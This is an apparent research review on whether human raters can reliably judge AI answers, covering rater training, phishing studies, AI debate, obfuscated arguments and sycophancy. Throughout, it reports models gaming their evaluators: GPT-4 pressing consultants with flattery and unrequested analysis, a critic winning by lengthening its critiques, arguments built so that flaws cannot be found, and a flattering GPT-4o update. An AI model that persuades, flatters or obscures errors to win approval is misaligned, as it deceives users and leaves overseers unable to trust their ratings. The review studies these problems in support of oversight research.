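Untrained raters reward bluffing, since the model gains by answering even when it is probably wrong. Raters with sharper judgement teach it to hedge when it is more likely to be wrong than right, and in some close cases. Raters who have only become more suspicious teach it to hedge even on a question it would get right four times out of five. This effect would be weaker if they also became stricter about hedged replies, but a lesson on misleading claims gives them little reason to distrust a reply that claims almost nothing.

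Training can also make raters suspicious of particular words. Suppose a course has taught them to treat emotional language as a warning sign. A user describes crushing chest pain, and the model drafts two replies. One urges him to call an ambulance immediately because he could be having a heart attack. The other calmly suggests rest and a doctor's appointment next week. A rater who applies the lesson mechanically might prefer the calm reply, and the user could die if he followed it. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't solve this problem, because she is suspicious of only one of them.

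The reward model would learn from enough such choices to penalise urgent wording. The language model could then raise its score by removing urgent words and exclamation marks, without correcting its errors or including crucial facts it had left out. If raters also distrusted statistics or confident phrasing, the model might replace precise, correct statements with vague ones that are harder to check.

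A developer can correct a general increase in strictness fairly easily. If raters score answers on a scale, the developer can test them on answers whose correctness it already knows and then adjust the approval threshold. This adjustment won't correct a bias against certain words. The developer can check for such a bias by giving raters pairs of correct answers that differ only in wording, one urgent and one calm. If trained raters consistently give the urgent versions lower scores where urgency is appropriate, the lesson needs changing before their ratings are used to train the reward model.

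## Whether the gains last and carry over to new attacks

A rater who takes a course in March may still be judging answers in December, after the model has changed. Many of the experiments described so far, including the Watchdog experiment with its briefings, tested people soon after the lesson. An employer needs to know whether the benefit lasts beyond a month and whether it extends to tricks the trainer never showed.

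### How fast inoculation fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al.) tested three lessons in five experiments with 11,759 people: a text about scientists' agreement on climate change, the *Bad News* game and the video on emotional language. The table gives each lesson's effect compared with a control group, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

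| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a refresher in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24* | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks, which is how people forget most things they learn. The video had a smaller effect at first but kept more of it. Maertens and colleagues say in their abstract that the effect of videos lasts a month, but in their discussion they say it lasts less than two weeks. The largest video experiment supports the estimate of a month.

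People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better, and memory mattered more than how motivated they felt to protect themselves. The video experiment compared three refreshers: one repeated the original video, one explained again how emotional language works, and one only reminded people that misinformation was a threat. After 29 days, the group that got the refresher on emotional language showed the largest effect, at 0.44. The threat reminder improved neither memory nor motivation, and people who got it did about as well as those who had no refresher. A trainer who wants raters to stay alert should therefore go over the technique again instead of repeating that AI can be dangerous.

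The evidence for refreshers is weaker than the table suggests. With the climate text, people who had a refresher did clearly better than the control group, but not significantly better than people who had read the text only once.

The three lessons were also tested differently. *Bad News* players rated only misleading posts, so the effect that faded could have been general suspicion rather than skill at spotting manipulation. The video's viewers had to distinguish manipulative posts from neutral ones, so their result of 0.23 is better evidence of a lasting skill.

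### The same trick on a new subject

PERIL, a US research group that studies extremism, followed people for slightly longer and tested them on an unfamiliar subject. In two studies for its *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, conducted between January and July 2026, more than 6,000 US adults watched either a short video or no video. Each video explained a technique behind an antisemitic claim. The one on Holocaust denial, for example, explained manufactured doubt, the use of misleading questions to undermine settled facts. Participants were then asked to identify the same technique in a post that had nothing to do with Jews.

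Immediately afterwards, 72% of viewers recognised the technique, compared with 43% of people who had seen no video. After about two weeks the figures were 72% and 58%, and after four and a half weeks they were 75% and 63%. The viewers' lead shrank from 29 points to 12 because scores rose by 20 points among people who had seen no video and by only 3 among viewers. Taking the test may have taught people what to look for, the later posts may have been easier, or less attentive participants may have dropped out. If people did learn from the test, regular test cases could give raters some of the benefit of a course.

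By the last test, 57% of the viewers could not recall the video, yet they still did better than people who had never seen one. This is consistent with the finding about memory, because Maertens and colleagues tested whether people remembered what the lesson taught. For example, a rater can forget the training session but still remember to read the sentence after a quotation.

PERIL also found that one video about blaming a whole group for the actions of some members backfired. Viewers became better at recognising the technique but found the antisemitic claim slightly more credible. A second test confirmed the result. Trainers should therefore check how a lesson affects people's beliefs, as well as whether they can recognise the technique.

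These results come from the researchers' own short brief, produced with a partner organisation, Boundless. It gives no margins of error and doesn't state how many people returned for the later tests. PERIL reports that a stricter check showed viewers weren't just calling everything manipulative, but gives no figures for it. The studies also tested only whether the gains carried over to a new topic when the technique stayed the same. They didn't test new techniques, which a model could learn to use if it were trained on ratings from people who recognise the old one.

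### From one conspiracy theory to the next

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI about one conspiracy theory would make people more resistant to others (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). They recruited 1,514 US adults who held conspiratorial views about either the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked for about seven minutes to DebunkBot, a chatbot instructed to argue them out of their theory with evidence. Others either read a list of facts or debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

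Talking to DebunkBot reduced people's belief in their own theory by about seven points out of 100 compared with the group that discussed pets. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Starting four days after this second incident, the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had talked to DebunkBot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

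The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 people, and the researchers had published their plan for it in advance. It asked about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. This time DebunkBot made almost no difference, with an estimated reduction of 0.5 points and a confidence interval from a 3.3-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. Costello and colleagues call the evidence for carry-over suggestive, but the near-zero result in the planned test is a reason to give it little weight.

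Even a clear reduction would not have shown better judgement, because the follow-ups measured belief in conspiracies, and people who had come to trust official accounts more in general would also have scored well. DebunkBot also made errors. In 34 conversations, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, so a company that used a chatbot to train its raters would have to check the chatbot's facts.

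### Training against phishing

The largest tests of whether training changes people's behaviour at work come from computer security. A phishing email tries to trick its reader into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. It resembles an optimised output in several ways. It imitates something the reader would normally approve, such as a notice from the personnel department. Its sender can try many versions and keep the ones that work, and one mistake among thousands of employees may be enough for the attack to succeed.

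Unlike raters, who know they are there to judge, staff come across phishing emails while doing other work. A strange sender's address often gives a phishing email away, but a wrong AI answer may have no such sign.

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who falls for one. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this practice on 14,733 employees of a large company, each of whom received eight fake emails over 15 months between 2019 and 2020. Half of the employees were shown an optional training page if they fell for an email. The page explained the clues they had missed and included a video and quizzes.

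The half with the training page did worse, clicking on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. They also did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. In a questionnaire with 151 complete replies, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought that the company had caught a real attack and would catch the next one.

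The same experiment also tested live help by showing two-thirds of the staff a warning above each fake email, either a short one or one that listed what was suspicious. The third without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the third with short warnings and 1,289 for the third with detailed ones. Warnings therefore cut clicks by about two-thirds in a company where voluntary training had not reduced them. But a real monitor would make mistakes, whereas the researchers added warnings to every fake email and to no genuine ones, so the staff never learned to ignore them.

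Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes. They estimate that if 100 people received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it. An organisation can therefore discover an attack that most of its staff miss. Raters with a similar button could alert a developer to a new trick before it had affected many ratings, if at least a few of them noticed it.

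A later trial gave a slightly better result for training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 staff of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Staff who clicked received one of four kinds of lesson, depending on their group, or only an error page if they were in the control group. The trained groups clicked less often than the control group, by an average of just 1.7 percentage points.

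### Why trained staff still click

Ho and colleagues found that staff closed the training page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson, and finished only 24% of lessons. The method also teaches only people who have just fallen for a fake email, typically about a tenth of the staff in any month. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth. By the end of the study, 56% of the staff had fallen for at least one.

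Requiring raters to complete a course may not be enough to help them resist persuasion. All staff at UC San Diego Health had to complete annual security training, and those who had done so in the past month clicked on simulated phishing links about as often as those who had last done so more than a year earlier. With no untrained group for comparison, the study could have missed a small permanent benefit. But if the training had helped at first and then worn off, recently trained staff should have clicked less often.

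The type of lesson may matter. People who had completed an interactive lesson, with questions about an example email, were 19% less likely to fail later than people who had received one without finishing it. People who completed more of the static pages failed more often. Since people chose whether to finish, those who did may have been more conscientious and already harder to fool. Lain and colleagues' *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) later found small gains from training. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary of that study, trained employees did no better than people who had only received emails warning them of the consequences of failing again, so the reminder may explain most of the gain.

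How often staff clicked depended far more on the email's content than on the training. The table shows the click rates for five of the ten fake emails.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

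Training cut clicks on the weak email about a login account by roughly two-thirds, but made no clear difference to clicks on the email about vacation policy, the most effective of the ten. An attacker who sent all ten emails equally often would have caught about 13% of recipients, while one who noticed which email worked best and sent only that would have caught 31%. Training would have given staff little protection against the second attacker, even though he only had to choose among ten emails that nobody had adapted to the training.

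Training could still work for raters despite this result. They can be given paid time for the course and practice with feedback, and their task is to judge.

### Learning to spot lies

Phishing training can teach people to spot clues such as a mismatched address, but the clues to lying are weak. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined research on 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying, without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. By the formula in the first section, these rates give a d′ of about 0.20, far below the 1.28 of the untrained evaluator in the example. Experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers and judges do no better than students.

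Training people to detect lies is hard partly because liars don't reliably look or sound different. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of studies have found no dependable sign of lying in people's behaviour. That includes the fleeting facial expressions that many commercial courses teach, so learning to look for them can't improve people's judgement.

Some verbal clues are better, but knowing them may not be enough. *I Told You So!* reports that people who knew more of the valid clues were modestly better at recognising true statements but no better at recognising lies. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* reports an experiment in which older adults learned to recognise valid clues in faces and speech but did not become more accurate at detecting deceit. The researchers suggest that some of them may not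 have used what they had learned, or may not have learned enough.

An AI's written answer has no face or voice, and training on human approval may remove the verbal clues too. *I Told You So!* points to a more promising approach, in which the questioner asks for details she can check against independent evidence instead of reading more into the answer she already has.

### An experiment with a model that adapts

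A direct test would train evaluators, optimise a model against them and then measure their discrimination again. None of the studies described so far did this. Ho and colleagues used templates from a security company's library, and the inoculation studies used posts that did not change in response to the lesson. Wen and colleagues optimised a model but did not test whether training could protect the evaluators.

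The experiment could use questions with known answers and two groups of raters. One group would take a course on misleading answers, and the other an equally long course on something irrelevant, such as formatting. Both groups would then rate answers from the same language model. The experimenters would train one reward model on each group's ratings, then use each reward model to optimise a separate copy of the language model, with the same amount of training.

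They would then test three models: the original, one optimised on untrained raters' judgements and one optimised on trained raters' judgements. The second is needed because optimisation could make answers more convincing whether or not the raters had taken the course. New evaluators, half of whom had taken the course, would judge answers from all three models without knowing which model had produced them. Using new people would prevent the original raters' practice from affecting the result.

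The main outcome would be d′, reported with the hit rate and the false approval rate. The experimenters should also record how many of each model's answers were right.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Trained evaluators discriminate better than untrained ones on all three models | The course teaches a skill that this amount of optimisation did not defeat |
| Their advantage disappears only on the model optimised on trained raters' judgements | The model has found tricks the course did not cover, so the course would need regular revision |
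| They do worse than untrained evaluators on that model | The model may have learned to imitate the signs of honesty that the course teaches people to trust |
| They approve fewer answers of every kind, and d′ stays the same | The course has made them more suspicious without improving their judgement |
| The model optimised on trained raters' judgements gives more right answers than the one optimised on untrained raters' judgements | The course has improved the training signal, even if the model can still mislead people |

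The last result could occur alongside any of the others, and a developer might care about it most. Suppose the model optimised on untrained raters' judgements gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the one optimised on trained raters' judgements gets 35 wrong. If evaluators approve 60% of the wrong answers in both cases, approved errors still fall from 30 to 21.

The final test would need only about 56 evaluators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false approval rate from 50% to 40% on one of the models. This assumes that each evaluator judges 20 wrong answers and that the correlation between her judgements is 0.1. If every judgement were independent, about 384 judgements of wrong answers in each group would be enough, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Finding out whether the advantage had shrunk from one model to another would take more evaluators.

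Collecting enough ratings to retrain a model would probably cost more than the final test. A cheaper version would leave the language model unchanged and have it write many answers to each question. A reward model trained on ratings from people who had taken the course would pick the highest-scoring answer, which evaluators would then judge. The experimenters could repeat the test with the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers to see how many it takes before the trained evaluators lose their advantage.

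## What evaluators can judge when they cannot check the answer

Suppose an AI claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. Its short proof is that the formula can't be written as a product of two simpler expressions, so its value can't be a product of two smaller numbers. A rater with no mathematical training tries every n from 1 to 20. She gets 43, 47, 53 and seventeen more primes, so she approves the answer. A mathematician tries n = 41, because every part of the formula is then a multiple of 41. She gets 1,763, which is 41 × 43, and rejects the proof. The proof's first statement is true, but the second doesn't follow from it.

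A course on manipulation would not have helped the rater, because the proof contains no flattery, false urgency or selective quotation. She checked it as well as she could but didn't know enough to see which case to try. The mathematician could also make a mistake, for instance if she had thirty other proofs to mark and this one looked neat and confidently written. But she already has the knowledge she needs, so a lesson or a reminder might get her to use it.

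A developer can find out why its evaluators make mistakes by showing some of them only the model's answer and others the answer with the model's argument. If people judge the bare answers well but do worse with the argument, they are being persuaded. If they can't judge the bare answers either, they lack knowledge, time or access to evidence, which training against rhetoric doesn't provide.

### Whether people check

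People sometimes don't look at evidence even when it is easy to reach. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people talk to a chatbot that was presented as a health assistant and gave them misinformation, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Some participants had no way to verify what it told them, some saw a sign that they could, some had to verify, and some could choose whether to.

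People who used the verification button found the false information less credible. But just seeing the button had almost no effect, according to Digital Trends, and only half of those free to choose used it. A warm, chatty manner made people trust the chatbot more.

Since the chatbot was spreading misinformation, lower trust was the right response. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking would also make people more confident in true answers, as it should. Those who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, but this problem doesn't apply to the group that was required to check.

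TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a research review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. Most of the reviewed studies measured how much people relied on AI, and few measured doubt or checking directly. Warnings that a chatbot may make things up had weak and mixed effects.

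The losses at each step compound. If half of all users check a doubtful answer, 80% of those who check reach the right verdict, and 90% of those act on it, only 36% of users are protected. Persuading everyone to check would double that figure, but only where a check can settle the matter. The rater with the prime formula checked it twenty times, and that was not enough to settle whether it was correct.

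### When professionals challenge the model

When evaluators ask a model to justify its answer, the evidence comes from the source they are trying to check, even though asking feels like checking. In the Boston Consulting Group study described earlier, consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that 244 consultants took part. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh focuses on 72 who tried to validate the model's output, whose conversations contained 4,339 prompts.

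GPT-4 defended its original recommendation in three stages. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered her and assured her of its effort, without changing its conclusion. It then used a wider range of appeals, such as presenting its errors as minor or writing "we" as though it and the consultant were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

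These were professionals working on a business problem, so expertise alone did not protect them from the pressure. An expert is better protected if she works out part of the answer herself before she asks the model to defend its answer. In this task, she might have calculated each brand's growth from the company's figures, and the model's apologies or extra analysis could not have changed the result.

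The study shows how the model replied, but not how often the consultants gave in or were wrong to do so. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might respond to a challenge differently. Walsh reports that users can ask for neutral, academic answers, and that companies can run a separate AI to criticise the first one's output.

### Giving the judge an opponent

A critic can help an evaluator who could never have found the mistake herself by pointing her to something she can check. Suppose a second AI tells the rater to try n = 41. She can do the sum, see that 41 × 43 is 1,763 and reject the proof.

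Debate extends this idea over several turns. Dunn describes one version in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*. One AI answers a question, and an opponent picks out the weakest step in its argument. The first AI explains that step, the opponent attacks the weakest part of the explanation, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to verify. The judge then has to check only that claim, provided the opponent has aimed at a real flaw each time.

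Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that short debates about long reading passages had failed to make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, this method worked when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further.

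A possible explanation for that last finding is that the side with the truth gains more when both sides become more persuasive, because it has better material to work with. But the hidden text also matters, because a debater who quotes a passage the judge hasn't seen gives her evidence she lacked. Carro and colleagues report that later experiments without a hidden text did not consistently find debate better than letting judges answer directly.

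Two recent studies had people judge debates between AIs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o, with relevant sources to cite, argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. For comparison, the same people judged other claims with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

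Carro and colleagues used claims about technologies few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged one claim, debated by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often judges in the two studies were right.

| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
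| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single-adviser setup resembles ordinary RLHF, where an evaluator sees one model's case for its own answer. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for right and wrong advice, so we can calculate how well people told the two apart. People ended up agreeing with about 84% of the right advice and 63% of the wrong advice. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.67, about half that of the untrained evaluator in the first section's example. When the adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer,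 half of them abandoned it, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain why people accepted wrong advice.

Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Debate helped sceptics less, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher with a debate than with an adviser.

The gain looks larger in the newer study, but its judges started below the 50% accuracy they could have reached by guessing. They finished about nine percentage points more accurate than people with a single adviser, though with only about 100 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, but counting votes seems to have helped a little.

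In both studies, one of the two answers was always right and its defender argued for it competently. Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. In practice, both debaters may be wrong, and they may be models that have learned which arguments win.

### Rhetoric inside a debate

Even when an opponent points out a flaw, the judge still has to recognise it as one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway the judge. Two AIs argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story that the judge had not read. Both AIs had the same facts and could not invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how the judge saw later arguments.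 They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. They kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

Each of the 369 human judges read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The four devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They all seemed to work about equally well, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any one of them.

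Better recognition might remove this advantage. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a device, and they picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But Liu and colleagues asked about the devices only after the verdict, so judges who had already rejected a side may have found that side easier to fault.

Even if training taught everyone to ignore the devices, these judges would probably not have become much more accurate. The devices helped the truthful side as often as the other one, so their effects on accuracy should roughly cancel out. Yet judges named the culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when she spoke second. The average is about 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. Most of their difficulty must have come from something other than the devices, such as having to reconstruct a crime from two partial accounts. (The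 effect of speaking order is itself uncertain. Each of the four stories had a fixed order, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.)

The evidence the judges focused on seems to have mattered more. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Careful readers may notice physical evidence and also do better for other reasons. But if focusing on physical evidence improved the verdicts, teaching these judges which evidence settles a case would help them more than teaching them about rhetoric. The teaching would have to be specific to the subject, because the evidence that identifies a thief differs from the evidence that shows whether a proof is valid.

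Training can also turn a critic into a persuader. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques. After the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, the judge stayed about as reliable throughout training, while a judge without a critic became steadily easier to fool. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

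The word limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw, and a human judge might be misled by something other than length. But unlike the studies with human judges, the experiment put the debate under pressure from training, and the debate withstood it.

### Flaws that nobody can find cheaply

Debate relies on the honest side being able to point to a mistake, but an argument can be wrong even when the honest side cannot point to one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

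Suppose an AI claims that a bridge design is safe and supports this with 4,000 estimates of the loads on the bridge's parts. The opposing AI has learned from thousands of other designs that bridges like this one tend to fail, so it is confident that at least one of the estimates is wrong, but it can't identify which. The AI that wrote the argument may not be able to either, because it might have produced estimates that each looked reasonable and together supported the conclusion it was arguing for.

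The judge can't rely on the opponent's confidence, because a dishonest opponent could claim to be just as confident when the design is sound. She could check some of the estimates. But if only one of the 4,000 is wrong and the opponent has to choose ten for her to check without knowing which it is, the chance of including it is 0.25%. If an engineer needs 15 minutes for each estimate, checking them all takes 1,000 hours. A city might pay for that when building a bridge, but no company would for a single training example.

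A general rule doesn't help her, because her verdict would no longer depend on whether the bridge would stand. If she accepts every long argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, models will learn to write long arguments with flaws spread out so that they are hard to find. She will also reject correct calculations if she rejects every argument whose opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere.

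No amount of training in resistance would help this judge, and neither would an honest opponent, because nobody in the debate can get the knowledge she needs with the time and effort available. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists further assumptions behind the case that debate training would produce honest systems, including one about obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different form of debate in 2025 meant to reduce the problem, but their work is theoretical.

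### What time, experts, sources and practice can buy

More time helps when the evaluator can find and understand the evidence. With another half an hour and a calculator, the rater testing the prime formula would have reached n = 40, where the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41 and so not prime. An extra week might not help her at all with a proof in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had three minutes for a long passage, were closer to the situation of the rater with the formula. Longer checks also cost more. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each claim. At $20 an hour, the rate Barnes used for her estimates, each verdict would cost about $3.70, and a developer that needs 100,000 of them would pay about $370,000.

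Given time, experts can check answers that other people can't, but they are expensive and few. A developer doesn't need them to check every answer. If ordinary raters approve 10,000 answers, and a mathematician checks 100 of them at random and finds ten wrong, then probably between 5% and 18% of the approved answers are wrong. That range is narrow enough for the developer to judge whether the raters' verdicts are good enough to train on. Sampling doesn't help with questions where the experts themselves are unsure.

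Access to sources solves a different problem for evaluators, but a dishonest answer can exploit it. During a student fellowship at the University of Chicago, Dunn designed rules for checking factual claims and then tried to defeat them. His strictest rule required several reputable sources for a claim, plus one that the evaluator had found independently. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition (foreseeing events by paranormal means) exists still passed, because a reader could take an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics as support for it.

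Dunn applied the rules himself instead of testing them on raters, and he read each source as generously as a careless rater might. He suggests that searches for the word bring up mostly believers' writing, because sceptics use it less. A rater who used lateral reading, leaving the answer to see what others have written about it, would find the same sources. To reject the claim, she would need some idea of how strong the evidence for such a claim should be.

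Practice works best when someone can tell evaluators whether they were right. The feedback exercises that improved people's discernment after inoculation games met this condition, because the researchers knew which items were misleading. Liu and colleagues' judges also had a practice round with immediate feedback before the main debate, but one round was evidently not enough to make them good at judging. A longer course could use the experts' sample, with their verdicts as the answer key. But practice on questions with known answers prepares evaluators for other questions only if both show the same signs of error.

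A developer can also make better use of the verdicts it already has by keeping only the confident ones. Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence after a debate on a scale from 0 to 100. The verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when confidence was at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer would need to collect more than three verdicts for each one it could use. A model trained on these verdicts might also learn to make people confident.

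### When human verdicts stop being useful

Ratings don't have to be accurate to be useful for training. They have to reward right answers more than wrong ones. For a model that can give either, the reward for being right is

extra chance of approval = hit rate − false approval rate

In Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, this difference was about 21 percentage points (84% − 63%). Raters like these make many mistakes, but their ratings would still push a model towards the truth as long as it didn't learn which wrong answers they tend to accept. If the difference is zero, the ratings contain no information about correctness, and training favours whatever else the raters like. If it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

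Collecting more ratings helps if the mistakes are random. After the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, judges were right 57.6% of the time on average. If every judge had that chance of being right on a question and they erred independently, a majority vote of about 70 judges would be right nine times in ten. But on some questions, judges may share a misunderstanding. If each judge has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority vote of 70 would be right only about one time in 20, and the wrong answer would look like a consensus.

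Human verdicts therefore stop being usable feedback on a type of question when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones even with the best help available, or when they make the same mistakes and the model can find them. Developers can measure this only on questions whose answers they know. For harder questions, they have to extrapolate, and the verdicts may stop being usable without anyone noticing.

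Developers have three main substitutes, and each moves human judgement to another place.

Automatic tests are easy to run, and persuasive wording doesn't affect their results. But someone has to choose the tests, and the chosen ones can miss an error. The prime formula would pass all forty tests from n = 0 to n = 39, even though it fails for some larger values of n.

Formal proofs go further, because a computer program checks every step. The program would have rejected the step from the formula to its values. A person must still confirm that the statement written in the program's language matches the question. If a model could not prove that the formula gives primes for every n, it might instead prove the true statement that the formula gives primes for every n below 40. A rater who can't read the notation might not notice the difference.

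Other AI models can judge anything people can, in any quantity, but they share some human weaknesses, as the long-winded critic showed. Debate doesn't reliably help them either. In Carro and colleagues' tests without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. People still choose the judge, write its instructions, and decide whether to trust its verdicts and when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see their critic-free model's accuracy peak and then decline, but a developer without those answers would have seen only a rising score.

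Tests and proofs are also unavailable for much of the work people want from AI. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade one value against another. Someone could check a summary by reading the whole source. But for a choice between values, such as how bluntly to tell a patient about a poor prognosis, experts have no answer to look up, and the quality of a reply depends in large part on what people think on reflection. Developers can't replace human judgement there, so they depend on raters who can distinguish a reply they would endorse from one that is merely pleasant to read.

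## Whether people can resist flattery and ideas they enjoy spreading

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she was tired, and that her sister is now angry. The chatbot replies that she was right to look after herself. She can't look up whether this is true, and she is glad to read it. Inoculation begins by warning people that someone may try to persuade them. That warning makes sense against a salesman or a propagandist, but this user wanted support, got it, and doesn't see the chatbot as an opponent.

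The same difficulty arises with ideas that people enjoy passing on, such as a mystical message that a chatbot seems to have written specially for them. People who like such a message may accept it and recruit others.

Users rarely notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research by Noshin and colleagues cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Participants in the Watchdog experiment likewise seldom flagged flattery. Training would therefore have to get people to examine the answers that please them most.

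### How ratings reward agreement

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply when she reads it. A woman who asks a chatbot for advice about her angry sister rates the reply before she has spoken to her sister again, so her rating can't reflect how well the advice worked. Even users who want honest answers tend to reward agreement, because people usually believe their own view is right, so an answer that agrees with them looks accurate.

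OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 describes how sycophancy got through its checks. Each change in the update, including the reward signal based on users' ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. Automated tests of the combined model also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary users whom the model might flatter.

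In a small user trial, OpenAI judged the update by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between models and how much people used it. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to seek.

The expert testers whose doubts OpenAI overruled came closest to catching the sycophancy. They knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, but they complained more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. This is weak evidence that experienced evaluators can sense flattery that ordinary users enjoy. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

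### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

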